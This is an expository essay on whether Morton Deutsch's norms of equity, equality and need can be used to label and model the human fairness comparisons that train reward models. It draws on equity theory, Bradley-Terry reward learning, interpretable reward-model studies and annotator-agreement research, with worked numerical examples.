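# Can Deutsch's norms of equity, equality and need organise the human fairness judgments used to train reward models?

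## Deutsch's three norms and how reward models learn from human comparisons

Distributive justice is the branch of ethics and social science that studies who should get what, such as wages, grades or hospital beds. In 1975 the American social psychologist Morton Deutsch argued that people draw on three main norms when they divide things. Equity means dividing in proportion to what each party contributed, equality means dividing in equal shares, and need means dividing according to what each party requires. Fairness researchers have used the scheme ever since.

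A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores answers written by a language model, and developers use the scores to train the language model further. It learns to score from the choices of raters, who compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. Some of those answers concern how groups fare, such as why one group earns less than another and whether anyone should do something about it.

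A rater who chooses between two answers about a pay gap may well apply some idea of fairness, even when not asked to. If Deutsch's norms organise such choices, a developer could find out which ideas of fairness a reward model has learned, and in what proportions. Otherwise, labels such as "equity" and "need" would suggest a pattern that isn't in the data. Deutsch studied students dividing small sums of money, and most later work on the norms also concerns people dividing money or goods. Little of this work involves raters comparing machine-written text, so most of it is only indirect evidence about reward models.

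### Equity theory and Deutsch's quarrel with it

When Deutsch turned to the subject, social psychologists had one leading account of fairness, known as equity theory. It began with the sociologist George Homans, who proposed in 1961 that people in an exchange expect each party's profit to stand in the same ratio to what that party put in. Someone who gets less than this feels angry. Someone who gets more tends to feel guilty, though less strongly. J. Stacy Adams wrote the idea as an equation between two people, X and Y:

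outcome of X / input of X = outcome of Y / input of Y

Adams held that inequity exists whenever the two ratios differ. He drew on Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance to argue that inequity creates tension, which people act to reduce.

To test this, Adams and co-workers hired students to proofread. They told some students that they weren't qualified for the standard rate but would get it anyway. These overpaid students worked harder than students who believed they had earned the rate. On hourly pay, they corrected more pages per hour. On piece rates, where extra pages would only have added to the overpayment, they caught more errors per page. Later studies confirmed that underpaid people reduce their effort but did not consistently support the claim that overpaid people increase theirs, as Deutsch (1982) reports in *A „méltányosság elmélet" kritikai áttekintése*, the Hungarian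 edition of a critical review of equity theory.

Elaine Walster, Ellen Berscheid and G. William Walster then extended the theory with a distinction that matters for inferring norms from choices. A person who has profited unfairly can restore actual equity by compensating the victim, or psychological equity by coming to believe that the victim contributed little or deserved to lose. Onlookers who cannot correct an injustice tend to restore psychological equity. The inputs in Adams's equation are therefore perceived inputs, and almost any division will satisfy the equation for someone with a suitable view of what each person contributed.

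Deutsch objected that the equation requires a common unit for adding up rewards as different as a good dinner, a mediocre concert and a kiss, and that nobody has found one. He argued that equity theorists studied each party's own thinking but neglected the bargaining between the parties over what should count as an input. He also objected to their assumption that groups produce more when pay follows contribution. In his 1949 study, groups whose members expected equal rewards outproduced groups whose members competed for rewards by rank, although individual output did not differ significantly. Deutsch conceded that the result might have been weaker if the tasks had not required people to work together.

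Deutsch arrived at the three norms by objecting to the scope of equity theory. When a family spends a disproportionate share of its money on a sick child, an equity theorist can say that all the members have equal inputs because they are equally members of the family, and that illness has lowered the child's outcome, so the extra spending restores the balance. Deutsch thought that such ad hoc stretching made "input" and "outcome" meaningless. It is simpler to say that the family distributes its money according to need. Anyone who labels raters' choices by norm may be tempted to stretch equity in the same way, since it will fit every choice if its terms are defined loosely enough.

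In his memoir *A Personal Perspective on the Development of Social Psychology*, Deutsch (1999) traced this dissatisfaction to two papers that the psychologist Melvin Lerner had urged him to write after a 1972 conference on the just society. One was the 1975 paper on equity, equality and need. A long critique of equity theory followed in 1977, then a programme of experiments, most of which Deutsch presented in his 1985 book *Distributive Justice*.

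### The three norms and when each prevails

The norms can be written as formulas for two groups of the same size, A and B, with shares s(A) and s(B), contributions c(A) and c(B), and needs n(A) and n(B).

- Equity: s(A) / s(B) = c(A) / c(B)
- Equality: s(A) = s(B)
- Need: s(A) / s(B) = n(A) / n(B)

The need formula is exact only when there are just enough goods to meet everyone's needs. If there is a surplus, the norm doesn't specify how to divide it. In a shortage, some people would meet the most urgent needs first instead of scaling down everyone's share.

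Deutsch's main hypothesis is that a cooperative group's main principle of distribution depends on its common goal. The principle will be equity when the primary goal is economic productivity, equality when it is to foster or maintain enjoyable social relations, and need when it is personal development and personal welfare. Deutsch's reasoning is functional. Gilgen (2022), in *Disentangling Justice*, quotes the 1975 paper on the "positive, circular relation" between the well-being of a group's members and how well the group works. For Deutsch, the values with a natural claim to count as just are those that help people cooperate effectively for their own well-being, and these values vary with the group's circumstances.

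Deutsch then asked what makes one goal dominate another. His answer was a rule of thumb, which he elsewhere called his "crude law of social relations", that the typical effects of a kind of relationship also tend to bring that relationship about. An economic orientation produces competition, impersonality and a habit of measuring unlike things on one scale, so a situation that already has those features should push people towards equity. Friendship and face-to-face contact should push them towards equality. Making people's needs more visible, or strengthening the sense of responsibility for them, should push towards need. If this is right, the wording of a prompt could have a large effect on raters' judgments. A question about "units" held by "group A" and "group B" is impersonal and quantified, and that alone might tilt raters towards equity.

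In Deutsch's main hypothesis, the group's goal determines which norm applies, whatever caused the disparity. Causes matter at a later step, chiefly under equity, because dividing in proportion to contribution requires knowing who contributed what. If two sales teams ended the year with unequal bonuses, Deutsch would expect people to apply equity because the firm exists to produce. What equity requires would then depend on whether the gap came from effort or from a lucky contract. If the same gap arose between two hospital wards, the expected norm would be need, even if the cause were the same. Many later studies find that people's judgments of disparities also depend on their beliefs about causes, which Deutsch's hypothesis neither predicts nor rules out.

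In a study loosely connected to Deutsch's laboratory, Sherry Deren asked 43 people, mostly patients and health-care staff, to rate illnesses and ways of choosing who should receive scarce treatment. The urgency of the condition mattered most for how much treatment to provide. There was also some sign that patients considered whether the sick person was responsible for the illness, while staff considered whether the treatment would work. The sample is small and the finding tentative, but it suggests that two people can consider different facts when judging the same scarcity.

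Direct evidence for the link between goals and norms is uneven. Gilgen built on Deutsch's scheme with survey experiments in which people in Switzerland, and students at Bern and Princeton, divided money among friends, employees, family members and scholarship applicants. She concluded, much as Deutsch did, that a fair division is the one that works best for the relationship. The earlier experiments at Columbia University are harder to interpret. In one, groups of three male students did the same coding task under four systems of reward. They rated proportional division fairest, followed by equality, need and winner-take-all. They expected to work hardest under the proportional system, but their effort and output were much the same under all four.

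Zuckert (1986), reviewing the 1985 book, noted that the students preferred the proportional system to equality by only a small margin, and that the stakes were low, the tasks simple and the participants similar. She also objected that Deutsch never directly discussed whether unequal rewards are just. He mainly attacked the claim that people need them as incentives. Her criticism is fair, and it limits what the experiments can show about raters, because raters are not asked to produce anything.

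An experiment by Rebecca Curtis, a co-worker of Deutsch's, comes closer to the rater's position. Pairs of participants practised a maze game and then chose a principle for sharing up to three dollars. Curtis told some pairs who had scored 80 per cent and who 20 per cent. Others learned only that one of them had done well and the other badly, as in the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose principles of justice without knowing their own position. Curtis also led half the participants to think that they felt friendly towards their partner and half that they did not. Behind the veil, 80 per cent of the friendly participants chose equal pay and none chose proportional pay. Among the friendly participants who knew that they had scored high, 33 per cent chose equal pay and 40 per cent proportional pay. Among the participants led to think that they did not feel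 friendly, 47 per cent chose equal pay behind the veil. Judging by the percentages, each condition had about fifteen people, so the figures are rough. Still, the task and the scores were the same throughout, and the favoured norm changed with self-interest and with feelings towards the partner. A rater usually has no money at stake in an answer, which resembles the veil, but may well belong to one of the groups in question or dislike the other.

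Deutsch himself made three qualifications. First, he did not recommend equity for economic groups. He argued that a rational cooperative would give its tools and tasks to the most able but take need into account when distributing consumer goods. Equity in rewards and power lets the people who hold the most skew the rules in their favour and keep their large shares after their contributions have shrunk. Second, he held that most real groups have more than one orientation, so their norms conflict unless they can keep the situations separate or let one orientation dominate. Third, he knew that the three norms were a selection. His review lists eleven values that people have treated as just, including effort, potential, reciprocity, supply and demand, and a guaranteed minimum.

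Deutsch also separated disputes about values from disputes about the rules that express them. In his example, a class may agree that a teacher should grade by effort but disagree over whether to measure it by the length of a paper, the number of references or the weight a student lost while writing it. Two raters who both believe in equity can similarly disagree about what counts as a contribution, so disagreement between raters is weak evidence that they hold different norms.

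### Two meanings of "equity"

The word "equity" has since acquired a second meaning, nearly opposite to Deutsch's. In much current writing on education, health and algorithmic fairness, equity means treating people differently according to their circumstances to offset disadvantage. Suk (2026), in *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research*, describes how specialists in educational testing moved from treating everyone the same, which she calls equality, towards treating individuals differently according to their needs or characteristics, which she calls equity. The ultimate aim of equity in this sense is to reduce unjust gaps in outcomes. Suk adds that defining the aim this way is a value commitment, and that checking whether anyone has met it requires knowing what causes the gaps.

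The two senses of equity can lead to different divisions of the same resources. Suppose one group holds more because it contributed more. Under Deutsch's equity, it should keep the larger share. Under the newer sense, a reader who sees the other group as disadvantaged would move resources towards that group, which seems closer to Deutsch's norm of need. Now suppose a rater explains a choice with the words "this answer is more equitable", and an annotator, who labels raters' choices by norm, files it under equity. If the rater had the newer sense in mind and the annotator Deutsch's, the label is the reverse of what the rater meant. Instructions that define equity as shares in proportion to contribution would avoid most of this trouble. From this point on, "equity" has only Deutsch's meaning.

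### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Developers use human preferences when a task has no checkable right answer. The practical reason, according to Nathan Lambert in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, is that judging which of two answers is better is far easier than writing a good one. Raters may use a graded scale, such as one with eight points and no option for a tie, but almost everyone reduces the result to two labels, "chosen" and "rejected". A preference pair consists of the prompt, the two answers and a record of which one the rater preferred, usually without a reason for the choice.

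To turn many such pairs into scores, developers use a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The reward model assigns each answer a number r, and the formula converts the difference between two numbers into a probability:

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If answer a scores 2 and answer b scores 1, the difference is 1, and the predicted probability that a rater prefers a is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.73. Only the difference matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same probability, and equal scores always give 0.5.

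Training adjusts the reward model to score the answers raters chose higher than the ones they rejected. For each pair, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice. In the example, the penalty is small if the rater chose a and about four times as large if the rater chose b. Once the scores are good enough, developers train the language model to write answers that score highly, so it learns to produce more of what the raters preferred. They usually add a second penalty if the language model drifts too far from its original behaviour.

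Lambert stresses how many influences this procedure combines into one number, including helpfulness, honesty, tone, length, the rater's culture and even the layout of the screen. Ideas of fairness also affect that number. Economists have long warned against reading too much into choices, and Lambert cites Amartya Sen's argument that a choice differs from a preference. A norm is one step further removed from the choice, because it is a reason for a preference. Recovering the norm from a preference pair therefore requires information from outside the pair. An obvious candidate is the cause of the disparity, if the prompt states it.

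### Learning judgments of fairness and treating users fairly

A reward model that has learned what people consider fair is different from a reward model that is itself fair. Most of the literature on "fair reward models" is about the second kind. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) addresses the concern that skewed preference data make a reward model serve some demographic groups worse than others. The method labels each preference pair with a sensitive attribute, such as sex or race, which may describe the user or the people in the prompt, and then trains the reward model under a constraint. One version, demographic parity, requires the average probability that the model gives to the answer humans preferred to be nearly the same for every group. Other versions compare groups only across cases that match on whether the model ranked the pair correctly,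 or on an attribute, such as age, that may properly affect the advice.

On a benchmark built from US census data on employment, the constraint reduced the gap in the parity measure from 0.037 to 0.007, and accuracy changed little (0.889 against 0.877). Choi and colleagues also prove that fairness in the reward carries over to the language model trained on it. These results don't show which divisions of goods the raters thought fair. A reward model could satisfy every parity constraint and still score proportional and equal divisions at random. A model could also predict raters' judgments about pay gaps perfectly but predict women's preferences less well than men's. The parity constraint is itself a norm, a kind of equal treatment, but the designers chose it, whereas Deutsch's norms concern the raters' judgments.

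### The 70/30 example

A small example will help compare the arguments. Groups A and B are the same size. A holds 70 units of some good and B holds 30. A needs 40 units and B needs 60, so the total of 100 is exactly enough to meet both groups' needs. A rater sees two answers about how to divide the 100 units, each recommending one of three divisions, with A's share first: 70/30, 50/50 or 40/60.

The prompt may also state why the gap exists. If it came from work, the groups contributed in the ratio 70 to 30. If it came from luck, they contributed equally. In Adams's terms, the present holdings are equitable after work, since 70/70 equals 30/30, and inequitable after luck, since 70/50 is 1.4 and 30/50 only 0.6. The three norms then favour these divisions:

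| Norm | Gap came from work | Gap came from luck |
|---|---|---|
| Equity | 70/30 | 50/50 |
| Equality | 50/50 | 50/50 |
| Need | 40/60 | 40/60 |

Only the equity row changes depending on whether the holdings came from work or luck. After work, each norm supports a different division, so a rater's free choice among the three would reveal a good deal about which norm the rater applies. After luck, equity and equality support the same division. A rater who wants to leave the holdings at 70/30 even after luck fits none of the rows, which is one reason some researchers think three norms are too few.

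A preference pair shows less about a rater's norm than a free choice would, because it offers only two divisions. Suppose a rater who goes by need favours 40/60 but is shown 70/30 and 50/50. The need norm does not by itself rank these two, but the rater will probably choose 50/50 because it is closer to 40/60. In the data, that choice looks the same as an egalitarian's. If the prompt does not state the cause, a rater who goes by equity and assumes the cause was luck will also choose 50/50.

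Can raters' choices about groups be sorted by the norm behind them? When a prompt states the cause of a disparity, does the rater's response show which norm the rater applied?

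## The view that fairness comparisons can be labelled by norm

The simplest way to sort raters' choices is to label them by Deutsch's norms. An annotator notes which norm each answer in a preference pair follows, and a developer counts how often raters favour each norm. Social psychologists soon adopted the three norms as a standard set, so a developer using them could compare the counts with decades of earlier research.

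Deutsch's norms also come with predictions about when people will apply each one. If he was right, raters should lean towards equity when a prompt concerns a firm, equality when it concerns a circle of friends, and need when it concerns a hospital. A researcher can test this by changing only the setting, keeping the numbers in the prompt fixed, and checking whether raters' choices shift as predicted. A label such as "helpful" can't be tested in a similar way because it has no accompanying theory of when raters will reward helpfulness.

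### A reward built from the norms

The view can be written as a formula for the reward model's score. Let x be the prompt and y an answer that recommends a division. Then

r(x, y) = Σₖ wₖ(x) · sₖ(x, y)

where k runs over equity, equality and need. The score sₖ measures how close the recommended division comes to the ideal of norm k. The weight wₖ(x) measures how much that norm counts with raters in the setting that the prompt describes. Deutsch's main hypothesis is then a claim about which weight is the largest in each setting.

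There are many ways to measure closeness. For the 70/30 example, a simple one will do:

sₖ(x, y) = 1 − |A's share in y − A's share under norm k| / 100

If the gap came from work, A gets 70 units under equity, 50 under equality and 40 under need. The table shows the scores, along with the total reward under two illustrative sets of weights. The weights for equity, equality and need are 6, 2 and 2 in the firm, and 1, 2 and 7 in the hospital.

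| Division | Equity score | Equality score | Need score | Reward in the firm | Reward in the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70/30 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 9.0 | 7.5 |
| 50/50 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 8.6 | 9.1 |
| 40/60 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 8.0 | 9.5 |

The Bradley-Terry formula turns these rewards into predicted choices. In the firm, the reward for 70/30 is 1.0 higher than the reward for 40/60, so about 73 per cent of raters should choose 70/30. In the hospital it is 2.0 lower, so only about 12 per cent should. The quantities are the same in both cases, so the difference in predicted choices comes entirely from the setting.

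In every row of the table, the equity score and the need score add up to 1.7. If a developer raised both weights by the same amount, all three rewards would rise equally and no predicted choice would change. The developer could therefore learn from this prompt how much more raters care about equity than about need, but not how much they care about either one. Learning that would require adding a prompt in which the group that contributed more also needs more. Without such prompts, a dataset could contain thousands of comparisons and still leave the weights undetermined.

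### Training a model on norm labels

Real answers rarely state a division as neatly as "70/30", so a developer needs a way to score ordinary prose. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that would suit this purpose. Its reward model first scores an answer on a short list of concepts that people can understand, called the "bottleneck". It then computes the reward from those scores alone, as a weighted sum with weights that depend on the prompt. The norm-structured reward has the same form. The paper did not use fairness norms as concepts, but a developer who did could proceed as follows.

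1. Annotators compare the two answers in a pair on each concept separately. They would say which answer comes closer to dividing by contribution, which comes closer to equal shares, and which comes closer to dividing by need. For 70/30 against 50/50 after work, the correct labels are the first answer for equity and the second answer for both equality and need.
2. A language model converts each prompt and answer into a list of numbers, and a small network turns that list into a score for every concept. It also estimates how uncertain each score is.
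3. Another small network reads only the prompt and produces a weight for each concept.
4. The reward model multiplies scores by weights and adds them up, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability of each choice. Training adjusts both networks until they fit the raters' choices and the annotators' concept labels, with equal emphasis on the two by default.

Labelling every pair on every concept would be expensive, so the system also chooses which labels to request. In each round, it selects the unlabelled combinations of a pair and a concept with the highest expected information gain. These are roughly the labels on which plausible versions of the model make confident but conflicting predictions, so the annotator's verdict will rule some versions out. With norms as the concepts, the system would probably request few labels for an answer like "split it evenly". It might request more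 for "support the group that has fallen behind", which could express either need or equality.

Laguna and colleagues tested the design on UltraFeedback, a collection of about 64,000 prompts with four answers each from a pool of 17 language models. They used ten concepts, including helpfulness, honesty, verbosity and readability. Over five runs, choosing labels by expected information gain raised the accuracy of the concept scores fastest. The second-fastest method combined the model's uncertainty about a concept with that concept's influence on the reward, while choosing by uncertainty alone made little difference. The model predicted the preferred answer about equally well under every method. Laguna and colleagues plot these results as curves without summary figures.

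The experiment is weaker evidence for norm labels than it first appears. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, supplied the concept labels, and the researchers then built the preference labels as a linear combination of the ten concepts. A weighted sum of the concepts was therefore bound to fit. The results show that a model can learn such a structure efficiently when it exists. The experiment could not test whether human choices about fairness have that structure, which is the point in dispute.

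Concept scores can also pick up information unrelated to their names, which researchers call leakage. For example, answers that recommend dividing by need may tend to be warmer in tone. If the need score also reflected warmth, a large weight on need would partly show that raters like warm answers. One precaution is to give the model separate features for style. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, added four named features to reward models: length, toxicity, refusal, and similarity between prompt and answer. They used HH-RLHF, a dataset of human comparisons from the AI company Anthropic. The models' AUC, a measure of ranking accuracy where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, rose from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84. This result modestly supports using rewards with named parts, this time with human choices, although none of the four features is a norm of fairness.

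### Looking for the norms in existing data

A sceptic may object that anyone who starts with three labels will find three norms. The evidence would be more convincing if the norms turned up in preference data without anyone naming them first. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method, WIMHF, for finding features in preference data without naming them in advance.

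The method converts each answer in a pair into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtracts one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each input using a few features from a fixed list, learns 32 features from these differences, each capturing a way in which answers in the dataset tend to differ. On average, four of the 32 are active for any one pair. A language model then reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and writes a short description of it, such as "uses emojis". Another language model applies the description to 300 further pairs, and the method keeps the feature only if the resulting ratings correlate with the feature's own values. A regression then estimates how much each feature raises or lowers an answer's chance of winning, controlling for answer length.

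Movva and colleagues distinguish between the preferences a dataset can measure and the preferences raters express in it. A dataset can measure a preference only if the two answers in its pairs differ in the relevant way. If both answers in every pair recommended equal shares, raters' choices would contain no information about their norms, however many choices were collected. Expressed preferences are the features that predict which answer raters choose. The first two steps of the method need no ratings, so a developer can check what a dataset can measure before paying anyone to rate it.

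Across seven datasets, the small set of readable features predicted raters' choices with an average AUC of 0.672, against 0.766 for a reward model that read the full text. On average, the features achieved 67 per cent of the reward model's improvement over guessing, and 84 per cent of what the underlying lists of numbers could achieve. The share ranged from 93 per cent on Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare chatbots, to 30 per cent on HH-RLHF.

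Movva and colleagues list 160 features with reliable descriptions, none of which concerns how to divide something between groups. The nearest comes from Community Alignment, a dataset built to capture differences in values, where an answer that "omits social justice, environmental, and AI/data themes" is 5 percentage points more likely to be preferred. That feature combines several topics and measures only whether an answer raises them, not which division it recommends.

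Raters may dislike remarks about justice because they have asked about something else, so the feature should not be read as hostility to social justice. In the same dataset, answers that emphasise sustainability are 34 points less likely to win, although three-quarters of the annotators place themselves in the centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues examined the pairs and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the user's question. For example, one user asked what to wear to a formal event, and the losing answer recommended renting or buying second-hand.

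Fairness norms may be absent from the list because raters do not choose by norm, or because the datasets contain too few pairs in which the answers follow different norms for these to appear among 32 features. The second explanation seems more likely, since most people do not ask chatbots how to divide resources between groups. In either case, nobody can audit these seven datasets for Deutsch's norms with this method, and a developer who wants to study those norms will probably have to write new prompts.

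PRISM and Community Alignment both told annotators to start conversations guided by their values, but they generated the answers differently. PRISM took its answers from 21 language models, and these differ mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage. Community Alignment prompted a single model for four answers with diverse values, and these differ much more in content. A fairness dataset could similarly prompt a model for one answer per norm, all of similar length and tone.

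WIMHF would need to include the prompt to label fairness comparisons by norm. It compares only the answers, because adding the prompt did not consistently improve its predictions. But whether equal shares also follow equity depends on the cause of the gap, as in the 70/30 example. Unless the answer repeats who contributed what, WIMHF could find the feature "recommends equal shares" but could not identify the norm behind it.

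Raters often favour a feature in one dataset and disfavour it in another. For example, jokes help an answer on Reddit and hurt it in HH-RLHF. Such shifts would be expected if the weights in the formula depend on the setting, although jokes have little to do with justice and the datasets also have different raters. Movva and colleagues found differences between raters within a dataset too. In Community Alignment, most annotators preferred lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18 per cent preferred paragraphs.

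The norm-structured reward as written cannot represent such differences, because its weights depend only on the prompt. If half the raters cared only about equity and the other half only about need, the formula would describe a compromise that no rater holds. A developer could give each rater separate weights, as Movva and colleagues did for the choice between paragraphs and lists. With 16 conversations from each annotator, separate weights improved predictions on that annotator's other conversations by up to 1.1 per cent. The gain is small, but it shows that a model can learn individual weights from a few conversations.

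### Whether annotators agree on the labels

Norm labels are of little use if annotators choose different ones for the same text. No study seems to have measured agreement on all three norms together, but several have measured agreement on concepts close to equity and equality.

Trager, Ziabari and colleagues (2022), in *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus*, had annotators label 16,123 Reddit comments using moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into a few basic kinds. The latest version of the theory splits fairness into "equality", which covers equal treatment and equal outcomes, and "proportionality", which covers reward according to effort, talent or input and is close to Deutsch's equity. There is no label for need. The nearest is "care", which covers concern with kindness and harm, but a comment can express care without taking a view on who should get what.

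At least three annotators read each comment. From 27 students who had trained for two months, the researchers kept the best five, judged partly by how well they agreed with one another. Even so, most agreement scores were low on Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The scores were medium to high on PABAK, an adjusted version that accounts for rare labels.

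The adjusted figures somewhat overstate how reliably annotators apply the labels. When the only options are "present" and "absent", PABAK is twice the raw agreement minus one, so a value of 0.64 means that annotators agreed on 82 per cent of comments. Any given moral concern is absent from most comments, and two annotators who never used its label would score a perfect 1. The disagreements that matter to a developer are about the few comments that might deserve the label, and the unadjusted kappa penalises those more heavily.

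Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, analysed the same corpus with equality and proportionality merged into a single fairness label, along with a set of news passages labelled by crowd workers. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, kept the two separate and had five language models score moral dilemmas on each foundation from −2 to 2. They also report agreement between people. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, by Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), annotators judged whether short claims about what someone deserves were reasonable, then chose a reason for their judgment: deserved, not deserved, partial, not partial, or something else.

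| Study | Who labelled what | Label | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skorski and Landowska | Trained annotators, Reddit comments | Fairness (merged) | PABAK 0.64 |
| Skorski and Landowska | Crowd workers, news passages | Fairness (merged) | PABAK 0.36 |
| Li and colleagues | People, moral dilemmas | Proportionality | Kappa 0.64 |
| Li and colleagues | Five language models, moral dilemmas | Proportionality | Alpha 0.53 |
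| Li and colleagues | Five language models, moral dilemmas | Equality | Alpha 0.50 |
| Machidon and colleagues | People, short claims about desert | Ground of the verdict | 72.7% raw agreement |

The rows are only roughly comparable because they use different measures. Alpha is related to kappa. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised alpha, advised researchers to aim for at least 0.8 and to draw only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.8. The alpha values for equality and proportionality are below 0.667. Care, the most reliable foundation in the same exercise, reached 0.72.

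The 72.7 per cent agreement reported by Machidon and colleagues overstates how far annotators shared a judgment about desert. They chose "deserved" 52 per cent of the time and "not deserved" 37 per cent, so they would have agreed on about 42 per cent of choices by chance. Correcting for this gives a kappa of roughly 0.53. Some of the remaining agreement probably follows from the verdict, since anyone who finds a claim reasonable will tend to say that the person deserved it. Annotators agreed on 88.1 per cent of verdicts across all the kinds of moral case in the study, so people seem to find it easier to agree on what is right than on why.

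Merging the two kinds of fairness also hides the distinction a norm label is meant to record. Skorski and Landowska illustrate the fairness label with the sentence "Everyone deserves equal access to healthcare regardless of income". An annotator using Deutsch's norms could reasonably label it equality, because of the word "equal", or need, because it makes treatment independent of ability to pay.

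Language models could make the labelling cheaper, but they would not remove the disagreement. Skorski and Landowska estimated which Reddit comments expressed fairness by weighting annotators according to their reliability. Measured against these estimates, human annotators missed 41 per cent of the comments that expressed fairness and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of the others. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, missed only 12 per cent but wrongly flagged 27 per cent. Newer models may well do better on both counts.

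The harder problem is that models can agree with one another without agreeing with people. In the study by Machidon and colleagues, three leading models chose the same ground for a justice verdict 76 per cent of the time, while models and people matched 65 per cent of the time. In one case, a seller claimed he deserved good publicity from a customer because the truck he had sold was nice. All the human annotators thought he deserved it, but the leading models all judged the claim unreasonable. A developer who had several models label the norms and checked only whether the models agreed might miss this gap.

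Separating proportionality from other concerns is also difficult for a classifier trained on human labels. Trager and colleagues trained BERT, an older language model, to reproduce the majority's labels. It scored 0.58 for equality and 0.37 for proportionality, on a scale from 0 to 1 that takes into account both missed cases and false alarms. It found a third of the comments the majority had labelled proportional. Few comments carried that label, which partly explains the poor results.

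Most of these difficulties come from free text in which the writer never says who contributed what. A developer can avoid many of them by stating contributions and needs in the prompt and having each answer recommend a definite division. If the prompt says the work was split 70/30, the equitable division is 70/30 by simple arithmetic, so annotators have no reason to disagree about it. However, such prompts look little like ordinary conversations, so a reward model might learn clear weights for the norms that don't carry over to less specific questions about pay or schooling.

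### Stated reasons and actual reasons

Some datasets ask raters to explain their choices, but these explanations don't reliably show which norm a rater applied, because people are often wrong about why they chose something. Movva and colleagues cite a 1977 paper on this by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. Machidon and colleagues give a similar warning about language models, whose stated grounds are not direct evidence of how they reached a verdict. There is a further reason to doubt explanations of fairness judgments. Equity theorists observed that onlookers who cannot correct an injustice tend to decide that the victim deserved it. A rater who dislikes group B might explain a vote for 70/30 by saying that A worked harder, and an annotator would label the vote as equity.

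Defenders of norm labels can reply that they don't need raters' explanations. In the norm-structured reward, the scores describe the answers and the weights come from the choices, so the calculation never uses a rater's account of the choice. There is also some evidence that explanations and choices are connected. Movva and colleagues took 5,000 pairs from Community Alignment with annotators' written explanations, which WIMHF had not seen. The explanation mentioned at least one of the pair's active features in 60.4 per cent of cases, compared with 33.3 per cent for four inactive features picked at random.

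A language model judged the matches in that comparison and was told to ignore direction, so it counted a match whether an annotator liked or disliked a feature. The result shows that people often mention a real difference between the two answers, but not that this difference influenced their choice.

Weights estimated from choices have a similar limit. Movva and colleagues point out that a feature that predicts raters' choices may not cause them, though a reward model can still learn it. The correlation may be enough for a developer who only wants to predict what the reward model will reward. Showing that raters apply the norm of need requires an experiment that changes only the needs stated in the prompt, to see whether raters' choices change. If a rater keeps choosing 70/30 however badly off B becomes, the need label is wrong, regardless of what the rater wrote.

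Equity is harder to test this way because the equity score depends on who contributed what, and raters may doubt what the prompt says about that or fill in what it leaves out. Two raters could give equity the same weight and still choose opposite answers because one thinks A earned its 70 units and the other thinks A was lucky.

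## The view that raters disagree mainly about causes

If raters share one norm of fairness and disagree mainly about who contributed what, a developer who counts how many of their choices fit each norm will mistakenly find several norms.

### The accountability principle

In *A Positive Theory of Economic Fairness*, the economist James Konow (1996) proposed the accountability principle, a rule that he thought people share across many settings. Under this principle, a person's fair share should vary in proportion to the relevant things they can influence, such as effort, but not with things they cannot reasonably influence, such as a physical handicap. Konow supported the principle with telephone interviews and written questionnaires.

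A later study, Konow (2000), in *Fair Shares*, tested the principle with real money. Pairs of students folded letters and put them in envelopes, and each letter added a credit to the pair's joint account. For a student i, the fair share of the account is

i's fair share = (letters prepared by i / letters prepared by both) × money in the account

Konow calls the number of letters a discretionary variable, because the students could influence it, and the credit per letter an exogenous variable, because he set it. In one version, every letter earned 50 cents and the students had more letters than they could finish, so one could earn more than the other only by preparing more. In another version, everyone had time to finish all ten letters, but one student in each pair received a higher credit per letter. With credits of 75 and 25 cents, one student brought in $7.50 and the other $2.50. The formula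 gives each of them $5, since they did the same work.

For some pairs, a student in a third room divided the account for a fixed fee. This is close to the position of a rater with nothing at stake. Konow reports that the experiments supported the principle, and that people in this and earlier studies largely agreed about which variables a person should be held responsible for. Only 24 of these disinterested students made decisions in each version, so this experiment alone provides modest support.

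Konow's accountability principle is a stricter form of Deutsch's equity. In Adams's equation, an input is whatever the parties perceive as one, so a student with the higher credit could claim to have put in three times as much as the partner. Under Konow's principle, that claim fails because the student had no influence over the credit. The same rule applies in the 70/30 example, where the two groups' contributions count as equal once luck is set aside.

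Konow did not expect a shared principle to produce agreement in practice. People may perceive the relevant facts differently, weigh the principle differently against other principles, or be biased by self-interest. Defenders of the view discussed here think most of the disagreement comes from differences over the facts.

### How one norm produces opposite choices

Suppose a rater goes by equity, but the prompt in the 70/30 example does not state why A holds more. The rater thinks that the gap came from work with probability p, and otherwise from luck. A's fair share is 70 after work and 50 after luck, so its expected value is

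70p + 50(1 − p) = 50 + 20p

Suppose also that the rater minds an unfair division in proportion to the square of the error, so that missing the fair share by 20 units is four times as bad as missing it by 10. If A gets y units, the expected loss is

L(y) = p(70 − y)² + (1 − p)(50 − y)² = (y − (50 + 20p))² + 400p(1 − p)

The last term is the same for every division, so the rater would ideally give A 50 + 20p units. If the only choices are 70/30 and 50/50, the expected loss is 400(1 − p) for 70/30 and 400p for 50/50, so the rater prefers 70/30 exactly when p is above 0.5.

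Asking raters to choose between a 70/30 and a 50/50 split can make a small difference in belief look like a large difference in values. A rater with p = 0.6 would ideally give A 62 units, and a rater with p = 0.4 would give A 58. Their ideal allocations differ by only four units, but the first rater chooses 70/30 and the second chooses 50/50.

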